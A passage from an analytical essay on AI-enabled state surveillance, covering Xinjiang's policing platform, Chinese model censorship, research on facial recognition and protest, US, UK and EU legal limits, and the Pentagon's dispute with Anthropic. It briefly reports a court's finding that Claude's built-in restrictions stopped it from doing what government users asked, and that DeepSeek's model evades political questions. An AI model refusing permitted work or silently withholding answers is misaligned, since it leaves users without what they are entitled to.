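Other obstacles are more serious than the price of tokens. Most of the cameras belong to shops, offices and homeowners, and many store their footage on the premises, so a government would have to persuade or force the owners to connect them. The system would process about 26 quadrillion tokens a month, roughly twenty times what Google said it was processing across all its products in October 2025. The cameras would also produce 864 billion frames a day, so even a model that wrongly flagged only one frame in a million would raise 864,000 false alarms a day, and someone would have to deal with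 them.

China is a more likely place for such a system, because the state already controls many of the country's cameras. Schneier on Security puts the total at over 600 million. On Patel's assumptions, monitoring the footage from all of them would cost $189 billion a year, close to one researcher's estimate of China's entire domestic security spending in 2017. It would make sense for police to start with railway stations and public squares.

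### Xinjiang's platform

The best-known attempt to combine collecting, linking, interpreting and acting on data is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, a region in north-west China where Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples live. Police began using it around 2016. In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, Barez, Friend and colleagues describe how it combined data from cameras, Wi-Fi sensors and checkpoints to pick out "risky" people. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) adds that the platform linked people's identity cards to their physical characteristics, and that officials sometimes acted on uncertain results.

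Human Rights Watch obtained the platform's mobile app and published an analysis of its code in 2019. The app flagged people for officers to investigate if they used too much electricity, avoided their neighbours or had certain messaging apps on their phones. Officers then visited them, asked more questions and entered the answers.

According to a leaked police bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64 percent, to internment camps that the government called education and training centres, and placed another 706 under criminal detention. Human Rights Watch later examined a list of more than 2,000 detainees from one prefecture and concluded that most had done nothing illegal or violent.

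The software was not very advanced. Human Rights Watch found that the app mostly followed simple rules, such as that officers should investigate anyone driving a car registered to someone else. The region made up for this by using more people. It advertised about 90,000 police jobs in a single year, and officials across the region stayed in Uyghur homes to watch the families and report on them.

Xinjiang therefore shows that a government can carry out mass repression with crude software if it has enough police and does not care much about mistakes. It is weaker evidence of what AI adds. A current language model could replace many of the clerks and some of the home visits, for example by reading a family's messages in Uyghur, so a similar campaign might need fewer people today.

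### Language models in Chinese policing and censorship

By 2025 Chinese agencies were moving in this direction. In *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) examined purchasing documents, company filings and job advertisements, and tested Chinese models. They found AI in policing, courts and prisons. Chinese authorities want courts to use it to draft paperwork and to recommend judgments and sentences. The speech-recognition company iFlyTek is a major supplier of such systems based on language models.

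The Chinese government is also paying for models that can monitor public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. Ryan and colleagues report that most commercial models, including DeepSeek's, don't handle these languages well enough, and companies have little reason to improve their models for so few customers. The languages have given their speakers some protection because police needed people who could read them, and state-funded models could remove that protection.

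AI has gone furthest in censorship, where it scans huge amounts of online material and deletes banned posts within seconds. Chinese law makes every company responsible for what its users write, which has created a market for censorship software. Large companies such as Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell theirs to smaller ones, making censorship cheaper. But over 100 job advertisements for censors showed that companies still needed people to judge political and cultural meaning. People have to train the software to recognise, for example, that a blank sheet of paper can be a protest.

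China's rules for chatbots cover the training data as well as the answers. Under a national standard issued in 2025, developers must exclude any source in which more than 5 percent of the material is "illegal or undesirable", and check at least 4,000 items from each collection by hand. Research cited in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek's R1 model avoided sensitive political questions in several languages, and that smaller models trained on its answers did the same. The censorship was therefore in the model itself, not just in a filter on DeepSeek's website, so people who download the model get it too. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a shift from deleting what people write to shaping what they think. An omission from a chatbot's answer may be harder to notice than a deleted post.

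Some users in China have also tried foreign models. In February 2025 OpenAI reported banning a group of accounts in a case it called "Peer Review". According to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, the users had used ChatGPT to fix code for a tool that monitored social media, to analyse screenshots of announcements for Uyghur rights protests, and to write sales material that described sending reports on protests abroad to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents. OpenAI could see this because the users relied on its servers, but nobody outside would have known if they had run an open-weight model on their own computers.

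Most of this evidence shows what agencies have bought, planned or tried. Purchasing documents don't record whether the police caught more people, or whether those people had done anything wrong.

### Whether facial recognition reduced unrest

Beraja, Kao and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect itself in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They studied whether local governments in China bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and whether it then reduced unrest.

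They took records of 9,267 protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database that extracts events from news reports. They also matched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with a list of 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms, and found 28,023 contracts for public security. They then compared each prefecture, a level of government below the province, with itself over time.

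When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 incidents, its police signed about 0.7 more facial-recognition contracts in the next quarter, an increase of 0.20 standard deviations. The average prefecture had only two or three incidents a quarter, so this is a modest response to a large shock. Purchases of high-resolution cameras rose more, by over 5,000. A year after buying AI, police forces hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks instead of on patrol.

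The second question is harder because police buy AI where they already expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI look as if it caused unrest. Beraja and colleagues solved part of this problem by using weather, such as rain or thunder, which affects the likelihood of protests but has nothing to do with police budgets. They used a statistical procedure to identify which local weather went with unrest on days when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. Then they checked whether that weather produced less unrest in places that had already bought more AI.

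With everything measured in standard deviations from the average, their main result is approximately

effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × (stock of police AI)

The effect was 0.92 in a prefecture with an average stock of AI and 0.69, a quarter less, in one with a stock one standard deviation higher. The reduction was more than half where police had bought both AI and cameras. Cameras without AI made no clear difference, which suggests that police could not identify the people recorded.

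The estimated reduction of a quarter is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval running from almost no reduction to about a half. Beraja and colleagues found that AI bought by hospitals, schools and other agencies had no clear effect, so the result does not simply reflect modern local government. Past unrest did not explain it either. But the AI was not assigned at random, and the data count only unrest that journalists reported. If the police forces that bought AI also got better at keeping protests out of the news, the estimate would exaggerate the effect. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors mostly leave reports of local unrest alone, and that results were similar for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest.

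The firms gained as well. Within two years of winning its first police contract from a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of nearly 49 percent. Some were for commercial customers, and the firms also became more likely to export. Contracts give firms money and access to government data, which they can use to improve other products. Beraja and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which AI strengthens an autocratic government and the government's purchases improve AI. They add that China's stability doesn't depend mainly on AI.

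All of this concerns the facial recognition of the 2010s, before police had models that could read messages or describe a video. The study is good evidence that better linking can reduce protest a little, but it doesn't show how better interpreting would affect protest.

More recent evidence is broader and less precise. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026) reports that the average score on an index of digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. Feldstein and Joshi consider AI a big reason, because falling prices let poorer governments buy tools that only a few could afford before. The rise is consistent with their explanation, but it doesn't show how much AI contributed, because the index also covers disinformation and internet shutdowns, and shutdowns don't require AI.

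### The calibration dilemma

Police who use AI to predict who might cause trouble must set a threshold, the level of suspicion above which the system flags someone. A lower threshold reduces false negatives (real threats that the system misses) but increases false positives (innocent people whom it flags as threats). In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

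Suppose a country has 100 million people and 1,000 of them are plotting against the government. Its police can choose between two settings of the same software.

| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of flagging a plotter | 99% | 70% |
| Chance of flagging an innocent person | 1% | 0.01% |
| Plotters flagged | 990 | 700 |
| Plotters missed | 10 | 300 |
| Innocent people flagged | About 1,000,000 | About 10,000 |
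| Plotters among those flagged | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 15 |

Although the loose setting seems very accurate, almost everyone it flags is innocent, because innocent people outnumber plotters 100,000 to one. The strict setting gives the police a usable list but leaves 300 plotters free.

Wrongly flagging people can also create enemies. In an interview with Gultasli (*Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*), Anastasopoulos argues that people put up with authoritarian rule partly because they expect the government to leave them alone if they obey. If it punishes them anyway, they have less reason to obey. In the example, if only one in every thousand wrongly flagged people became a plotter, the loose setting would create about 1,000 new plotters, slightly more than it caught, while the strict setting would create ten.

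Anastasopoulos and Lian think better AI can't solve the problem. Plotters will always be rare. People also learn what the software looks for and leave their phones at home or write in coded language, so a model trained on last year's behaviour becomes outdated. And local officials still distort the data, sometimes by inventing threats when Beijing wants vigilance.

Some trade-off will remain, but better AI can make it much less severe. Suppose the police run a second check on everyone the loose setting flagged, perhaps by having a language model read their messages. If this check recognises 90 percent of the plotters and wrongly flags 1 percent of the innocent people, the police end up with 891 plotters and about 10,000 innocent people. They catch 191 more plotters than with the strict setting, without flagging more innocent people. The improvement would be smaller if both checks made the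 same mistakes, for example by relying on the same faulty records. Language models matter here because reading a million people's messages used to require a huge staff of analysts.

The number of police matters too. If every flagged person took two days of an officer's time, the loose setting would keep about 9,100 officers busy for a year, and the strict one about 100. A large police state has enough officers to do either search once, but not enough to repeat the loose one every week, which real-time prediction requires.

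### Zero-covid as a case of whiplash

Anastasopoulos and Lian cite the end of China's Covid-19 controls as an example of what happens when a government sets the threshold too low. They argue that anger built up because many people got red codes without an explanation or a useful way to appeal. In October 2022 a protester on Beijing's Sitong Bridge hung banners attacking the country's leader, and in November protesters held up blank sheets of paper before the government gave way. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this cycle of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash".

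The description fits, but the codes are a doubtful test of predictive AI. They depended largely on test results and on where people had been, which takes a database and some rules. Officials in Henan gave the depositors red codes on purpose, so those codes were not false positives in the statistical sense. The government also had other reasons to end the controls, which were ruining local budgets and failing to stop the spread of the newer Omicron variant.

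The protests are better evidence of what surveillance can and can't do. One man got his banners up in the most heavily guarded city in China, a clear false negative. The larger protests started after a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, killed ten people, and many blamed the lockdown for slowing the victims' escape. No record of individual behaviour would have predicted the fire or how people in Shanghai would react to it. Afterwards, though, police used phone location data to find people who had been near the protests. Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that AI is much better at identifying people once the police know where to look than at picking future opponents out of a whole population.

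### Why a ruler might accept the mistakes

A ruler may not mind false positives, because fear also deters people. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a "dictator's dividend", in which people who believe an all-seeing algorithm is watching will censor themselves, even if the algorithm is bad or nobody looks at its output. They call this the "panopticon bluff".

The example with 1,000 plotters makes the ruler's case stronger than has been suggested. The deterrent is how much plotting raises the chance that the police will come. Plotting raises that chance from 1 percent to 99 percent under the loose setting, a difference of 98 points, and from 0.01 percent to 70 percent under the strict setting, a difference of about 70 points. A ruler who cares mainly about deterrence would choose the loose setting and accept a million false flags, especially if most of them led only to a warning.

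Xinjiang fits this reply better than it fits the theory of whiplash. If the platform had kept flagging people at the rate of that week in June 2017, and never flagged anyone twice, it would have flagged almost 1.3 million people in a year, about one in eight residents of southern Xinjiang. When a government flags that many people, obedience no longer protects them well, and by Anastasopoulos's argument many should have turned against the government. They may have done so privately, but no large revolt followed, and the government kept the camps for at least two years. The platform flagged people from minorities that the government already policed heavily, and most other Chinese citizens had no reason to fear a camp. Zero-covid, by contrast, restricted nearly everyone, including well-educated people in Beijing and Shanghai.

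The political damage from false positives depends on who suffers them and whether those people can organise. A government that confines its mistakes to an isolated minority can be wrong very often and suffer little damage.

Fear also wears off when people see the system fail. After the 2022 protests, Iran installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but many women kept going out with their hair uncovered. The cameras also did not stop millions of people from joining protests in all 31 provinces in January 2026. The government survived, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, because its forces and foreign militias fired on the crowds, and the number of dead may have passed 30,000. Once fear of surveillance no longer deterred protesters, the outcome depended on whether armed men would obey the order to shoot.

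## Checking whether legal and political limits on surveillance hold

In an inclusive state, courts, legislators, local governments and people who refuse to take part should be able to stop abuse long before anyone orders troops to shoot. But a limit can exist formally for years without stopping any abuse, so an assessor needs to know the signs that each limit is working or failing.

| Limit | Sign that it works | Sign that it fails |
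|---|---|---|
| Warrants | Judges turn down some applications | Agencies get the same information another way, for example by buying it |
| Bans on reusing data | One agency refuses another's request for its records | Tax or health records turn up in police work |
| Independent courts | The government loses cases and obeys the rulings | It ignores rulings, or wins whenever it mentions national security |
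| Legislative oversight | Legislators get accurate figures and change the law | They renew powers without debate, or learn about programmes from the press |
| Separate databases | Combining records takes a new legal decision each time | One search covers many agencies' records |
| Local refusal | A town can switch off its cameras and keep its data | Outsiders search the data anyway |
| Refusal by suppliers or staff | Those who refuse keep their contracts and jobs | The government punishes them or finds someone else |

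The United States has all seven limits, and its government strained each of them in 2025 and 2026.

### Buying data instead of getting a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches, which often means that police need a judge's warrant. In 2018 the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* that this applies to location records from phone companies. On 29 June 2026 it extended this protection in *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about a bank robber whom police found by asking Google which phones were near the bank. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a 6–3 vote. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do". According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the court did not decide whether the warrant in the case was good enough.

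Lower courts have also refused some very broad requests. In Mississippi, the FBI applied for four "tower dumps", which are records of every phone that connected to a particular cell tower. A magistrate judge rejected all four in early 2025, and Cushing reports that a second judge has since upheld the decision.

However, police can often buy similar information. Many phone apps pass their users' locations to advertisers, and data brokers collect and sell this data. *Carpenter* does not explicitly cover such sales, as TechSpot points out. In *Chatrie*, the police demanded the data from Google rather than buying it. Government lawyers can therefore still argue that a purchase is not a search.

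The FBI's director told the Senate in 2023 that the bureau had stopped buying location data. In March 2026, Senator Ron Wyden asked his successor, Kash Patel, to commit to not buying it. Patel answered that the FBI does buy commercially available information, which had produced "some valuable intelligence". FEDagent's *FBI Resumes Buying Commercial Data Renewing Debate Over Warrantless Surveillance* adds that the FBI later stressed that Patel had not said this information included location data. The evidence about Customs and Border Protection (CBP) is more specific. Cox (2026), in *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements*, describes an internal document showing that CBP tracked phones with location data from the online advertising industry.

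According to *FBI is buying data that can be used to track people* (2026), Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, defends the purchases by arguing that if anyone can buy the data, the FBI should be able to use it too. It would be odd if a marketing company or a foreign spy could look at records that a detective hunting a kidnapper could not. But unlike a marketing company, the FBI can arrest people. The argument was also easier to accept before AI models could read everything an agency bought, because nobody had time to read most of it.

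Wyden and Senator Mike Lee, a Republican, have proposed requiring a warrant for such purchases. The House passed a similar bill in 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2025, Montana became the first state to restrict the practice. Congress may not know how much data agencies buy. In *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, Sherman (2026) argues that Congress should make agencies disclose this.

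### Merging federal databases

American agencies have traditionally kept their records apart. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits how they share personal data. Congress also made tax returns confidential after the Watergate scandal, because President Nixon had tried to use them against his opponents. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with one another, citing waste and fraud.

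The next month the tax agency, the IRS, agreed to help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) find people it wanted to deport. The acting head of the IRS left soon afterwards, but the agreement remained in place. ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people. In August the IRS supplied only about 47,000, mainly because it could not match the rest to its records. In November a federal judge in Washington, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, blocked further sharing. She later found that the IRS had broken the confidentiality law about 42,695 times, but an appeals panel in a separate case declined to block the agreement.

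Something similar happened with health records. In June 2025 the agency that runs Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, gave enrolment data to the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE. A judge in California stopped immigration officers from using data from the states that had sued, then in December allowed them to use basic details such as addresses. In January 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that a tool built for ICE by the software company Palantir used addresses from the health department, among other sources, to map neighbourhoods with many possible targets.

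The courts were therefore still limiting surveillance, but slowly. By the time Kollar-Kotelly ruled, ICE had held the addresses for three months, and a court can't erase what officers have already learned. Keeping databases separate prevents this problem because nobody has the combined records.

Merging records also spreads errors. In 2025 the government connected SAVE, a system for checking immigration status, to Social Security records and let states run their whole voter rolls through it. Texas checked its 18 million voters and got back the names of 2,724 possible non-citizens. When one Texas county reviewed the 97 people on its list, it found that about a quarter had already given the state proof of citizenship. The number is small, but each of these people could have lost their registration because of an out-of-date record.

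### Immigration enforcement and licence-plate cameras

ICE has many other tools. Cushing describes a leaked list of what officials across the agency can use, including phone location data, facial recognition apps and software for approaching people undercover online. One app, Mobile Fortify, lets an officer photograph someone on the street and compare the face with government records. Illinois and Chicago said in a January 2026 lawsuit that officers had used it more than 100,000 times. According to a government document, people may not refuse the scan, and the photographs, including those of citizens, are kept for 15 years. In one reported case, the app gave two different names for the same woman.

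Licence-plate cameras show how hard it is for a town to refuse surveillance. Flock Safety, the best-known supplier, has sold cameras to thousands of police forces. Each camera records every passing car, and police forces that join the national network can also search other towns' cameras. In May 2025, 404 Media found that local police had run more than 4,000 searches for immigration purposes, although ICE had no contract with Flock. That month, a Texas sheriff's office searched over 83,000 cameras for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family was worried about her safety, but records published later showed his deputies had opened a death investigation into the abortion.

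Illinois bans the use of its license plate data for immigration enforcement. When state officials audited Flock in August 2025, they found that Customs and Border Protection could search Illinois cameras anyway. Flock then paused its work with federal agencies. By early 2026, about 30 towns and cities had cancelled their contracts or switched off their cameras, which is more than most opponents of surveillance achieve in court. Local refusal worked once people knew about the searches, and they knew because Flock's system requires officers to enter a reason for each search and keeps the entries. A state that wants local refusal to be effective should require such logs and let outsiders read them.

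### A surveillance law that lapsed and kept working

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies, without a court order for each person. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. They also collect messages between these targets and people in the United States. FBI officers can then search the collected messages for an American's name without a warrant.

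Critics want a warrant requirement because of past abuses. A court opinion released in 2023 revealed that the FBI had made more than 278,000 improper searches over several years, including searches for people at racial justice protests and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI then tightened its internal rules, and Congress wrote them into law in 2024. A proposal to require a warrant failed in the House that year on a 212–212 vote.

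| Year | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The 94 percent fall between 2022 and 2025 is good evidence that oversight changed the FBI's behaviour. But the latest change was a 34 percent rise, which an official report describes as a slight increase. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the main independent body that might have examined the reasons, has had too few members to act formally since Trump dismissed three in January 2025.

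Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, for the first time since Congress passed it in 2008. Guariglia (2026) describes in *Keep Pushing* how a bipartisan group held out for a warrant rule that spring. ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* also attributes the lapse to Democrats' objections to Bill Pulte, Trump's choice as acting intelligence chief, and to Trump tying the extension to an election bill. The lapse was therefore only partly a victory for privacy.

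The end of Section 702 also changed little in practice. The intelligence court had approved the programme for another year in March, and Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that such approvals remain valid until they expire, so collection can continue until about 17 March 2027, nine months after the law ended. After that, the agencies would generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is working for a foreign power. Two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap "if necessary", which might bypass Congress.

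The government says it needs the programme because more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it (Michigan Public, 2026). A warrant rule would apply to the searches that critics want to restrict, and the government could still collect foreigners' messages. A fairer objection to the rule is that officers may need to search quickly for the victim of a foreign hacker or kidnapper, though warrant proposals usually include exceptions for emergencies.

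In November, the programme's supporters in both parties hoped to add its extension to the annual defence bill before the newly elected Congress took office. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, points out that the incoming Democratic majority would probably have reformed the programme. More than 25 civil society groups objected that this would avoid a proper debate. The bill's text had not been settled by mid-November. Even the reformers' proposals would protect only Americans, so a warrant rule would not help a Gmail user in Kenya.

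### What agencies have done and what people fear

Critics sometimes go beyond the evidence. TagTeam's *US government ramps up mass surveillance with help of AI tech* says Patel confirmed that the FBI buys location histories to track Americans, but his answer was vaguer. Documents and court findings do establish that agencies have bought personal data, transferred tax and health records for immigration enforcement, and searched data from local licence-plate cameras.

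None of this establishes that any agency has a language model reading everything it buys about every American. The last section's estimate of the cost of watching all the country's cameras was also a calculation, not a description of an existing programme. Uren (2026) writes in *FBI Says Why Get a Warrant When You Have Kash* that abuse of purchased data used to be a theoretical risk and now feels more immediate. The government could lawfully buy most of what it still lacks for surveillance on this scale, which is why one AI company's contract became so important.

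### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The contract terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without human control. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. The undisputed facts appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

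On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a "supply chain risk", or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

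Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation that followed was narrower and concerned military systems. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws.

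| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on military purchases | A 2018 law on supply chain security |
| Whose sabotage counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | One district judge, Rita Lin | Three judges of the D.C. Circuit appeals court |
| First ruling | 26 March: suspends the government's measures | 8 April: refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the government, 2–1 |
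| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing |

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. The department's case depended on a four-page memo warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. But it was undisputed that Anthropic cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the department has it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. The day after the designation, the official who had written the memo emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". In April, according to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

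The D.C. Circuit judged the same dispute differently. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's view of the risk. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. The majority held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its opinions on AI regulation.

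Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her colleagues worried more that the model was unpredictable. That is a reasonable worry about any language model, so it is a weak reason to single out this one. The built-in restrictions are a better reason because they differ between companies. But Lin's account weakens that reason, because the best-documented refusals came from the commercial version of Claude, which a health agency was using instead of the version built for government.

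In early September a senior official said that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk, despite Lin's decision (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). He had a legal basis, because the designation under the 2018 law was being challenged in a different court. After the first round of rulings in April, MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon and its contractors could not use Claude for military work, but that other agencies could still use it, as could contractors in their other business.

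The position in early December was probably much the same. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The full D.C. Circuit is not known to have ruled on the rehearing request. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant a rehearing because it has overturned three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

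### Who should decide what the military may do with AI

The government's best argument is that voters elected the president and Congress, not Amodei, so a supplier should not be able to veto a use that existing law allows. A department official claimed that Anthropic had offered exceptions only if the military phoned to ask for them, which could be disastrous in a crisis. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Another company might set worse conditions, such as refusing to help defend an allied country where it hopes to sell its products.

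The department also said publicly that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance was illegal. Nothing in Lin's account of the facts suggests that the department had asked Claude to do it.

Anthropic's best argument is that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address", as Amodei wrote to the department. An agency may lawfully buy the movements, purchases and browsing records of millions of people, and the law places few limits on using a model to turn them into a file on each person. A promise to stay within the law is therefore a weak protection until Congress updates the law. Anthropic also argued that its models were not reliable enough for either use, which a manufacturer is well placed to judge. It offered to help the department move to another supplier.

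Under either side's arguments, the department could stop buying Claude and use something else, and Lin said that it was free to do so. The harder issue is whether it may also punish the company. In its request for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. If the ruling stands, other suppliers will know that they can lose far more than the contract by refusing one of its terms, and fewer will refuse.

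Even when governments don't punish suppliers for refusing, their refusal is a weak limit. Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude, so it depended on the department to keep its word. Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's break with the department. After public criticism, OpenAI added a clause against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans, so Anthropic's refusal may have had some effect on OpenAI's terms. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit that had stored Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, but *The Guardian* reported that the unit had already moved the data elsewhere.

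### Britain's exemptions

British law has stronger protection than American law in one respect, which is that both a minister and a senior judge must approve warrants for the most intrusive surveillance. But Britain has no general AI law, and its intelligence agencies are exempt from many of the rules that cover other public bodies. For example, they don't have to publish details of the algorithms they use in important decisions, as government departments do. They also have a separate data protection regime, and a minister can certify that national security exempts them from much of it.

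Recent laws have loosened these limits. A 2024 Act made it easier for the intelligence agencies to keep large datasets in which people have "low or no" expectation of privacy, such as some public posts. Ministers said the agencies needed such data partly to train AI. A 2025 Act lets ministers apply the intelligence agencies' looser data rules to some of their joint work with the police.

England and Wales have no dedicated law on police facial recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that police in South Wales had used it unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where. Forces then wrote clearer policies and kept using it. London's police scanned over three million faces in the year to September 2025, made 962 arrests and counted ten false alerts. The error rate is very low because the system compares faces with a list of wanted people and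 doesn't try to predict who might commit a crime. However, eight of the ten people it misidentified were Black, and the error rate doesn't measure whether the right people are on the list. The government began consulting on a dedicated law in December 2025.

### The EU's bans and their exceptions

The EU's AI Act bans some kinds of surveillance outright, although several of the bans have exceptions.

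| Rule | In force in December 2026? | Main exception or gap |
|---|---|---|
| No live facial recognition by police in public places | Yes, since February 2025 | Searches for missing people and certain victims, imminent threats to life, terrorism, and suspects in listed serious crimes |
| No predicting that someone will commit a crime from their profile or personality alone | Yes, since February 2025 | Software that supports a human judgement based on facts about a crime |
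| No building of face databases by scraping the internet or camera footage at random | Yes, since February 2025 | None for police |
| Testing, records and human oversight for high-risk police systems | No: due in August 2026, but the EU moved to delay it to December 2027 | Some checks on police facial recognition in recorded footage wait too |
| National security and military uses | The Act does not apply | The government has the first say on what counts as national security |

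To use live facial recognition under one of the exceptions, a country must first pass a law allowing it. A judge or independent authority must then approve each use, within 24 hours in an emergency. These are serious conditions, and an assessor can check whether they are applied by finding out how often the authority has refused approval.

Hungary was an early test of the EU's ban. In March 2025 its parliament banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who committed minor offences, including attending a banned march. Legal experts argued that this broke the AI Act, because attending a march is far less serious than the crimes the Act lists as exceptions. The European Commission said it would examine the law but did not stop it before the march. The mayor of Budapest held the march in June as a city event, well over 100,000 people came, and police fined none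 of them for attending. The mayor's refusal to cancel the march and the size of the crowd protected the marchers that day more than the EU's ban did, but prosecutors later charged the mayor.

### Who buys surveillance AI from abroad

Countries that can't build surveillance AI can buy it. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by Beraja and colleagues, covers 1,636 international AI deals involving 136 importing countries. Chinese companies made 201 of the facial recognition deals, and American companies made 128.

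China sold facial recognition disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies. American AI exports had no such pattern, and neither did China's exports of other advanced technologies. Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy facial recognition from China in years of domestic unrest, much as Chinese police bought more of it after local protests.

Weak democracies then declined on measures of political freedom, whether they had bought from China or the United States, while mature democracies did not. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which the same shock can have opposite effects. It also suggests that choosing an American supplier does little by itself to protect a weak democracy.

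Nobody knows whether the technology caused the decline. A president who plans to stay in power may buy cameras and weaken the courts in the same year, but would have weakened the courts even without the cameras. Unrest could also lead to both. For exports, Beraja and colleagues had no equivalent of the weather data they used in China. A list of deals doesn't show what a government did with the equipment. The similar results for Chinese and American sales may mean that the technology is harmful wherever it comes from, or that the buyers were already headed for decline.

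Newer evidence shows more companies selling a wider range of surveillance products. In September 2025 Amnesty International reported that Pakistan could monitor at least four million phones at a time with a system that relied on technology from a German company and an Emirati one. Pakistan's internet firewall used equipment from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, after an earlier version had used a Canadian product. Documents leaked from Geedge that month showed that it also had customers in Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Myanmar. An Associated Press investigation found that American companies had helped design and equip China's police systems. In March 2026 the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, estimated that 11 African governments had spent at least $2 billion on Chinese-built surveillance systems.

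Rich democracies also buy surveillance technology. In August 2025 ICE revived a $2 million contract with Paragon, an Israeli-founded company whose spyware can break into phones and read encrypted messages. The Biden administration had paused the contract to check whether it complied with a 2023 order restricting such purchases. In 2026, for the first time in over 50 years, V-Dem did not classify the United States as a liberal democracy, citing weaker checks on the president by the courts and Congress. The United States was a mature democracy by the standards of Beraja and colleagues, but their finding that such countries have little to fear from buying surveillance technology may no longer apply to it.

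## Judging whether an AI-backed despotism could become permanent

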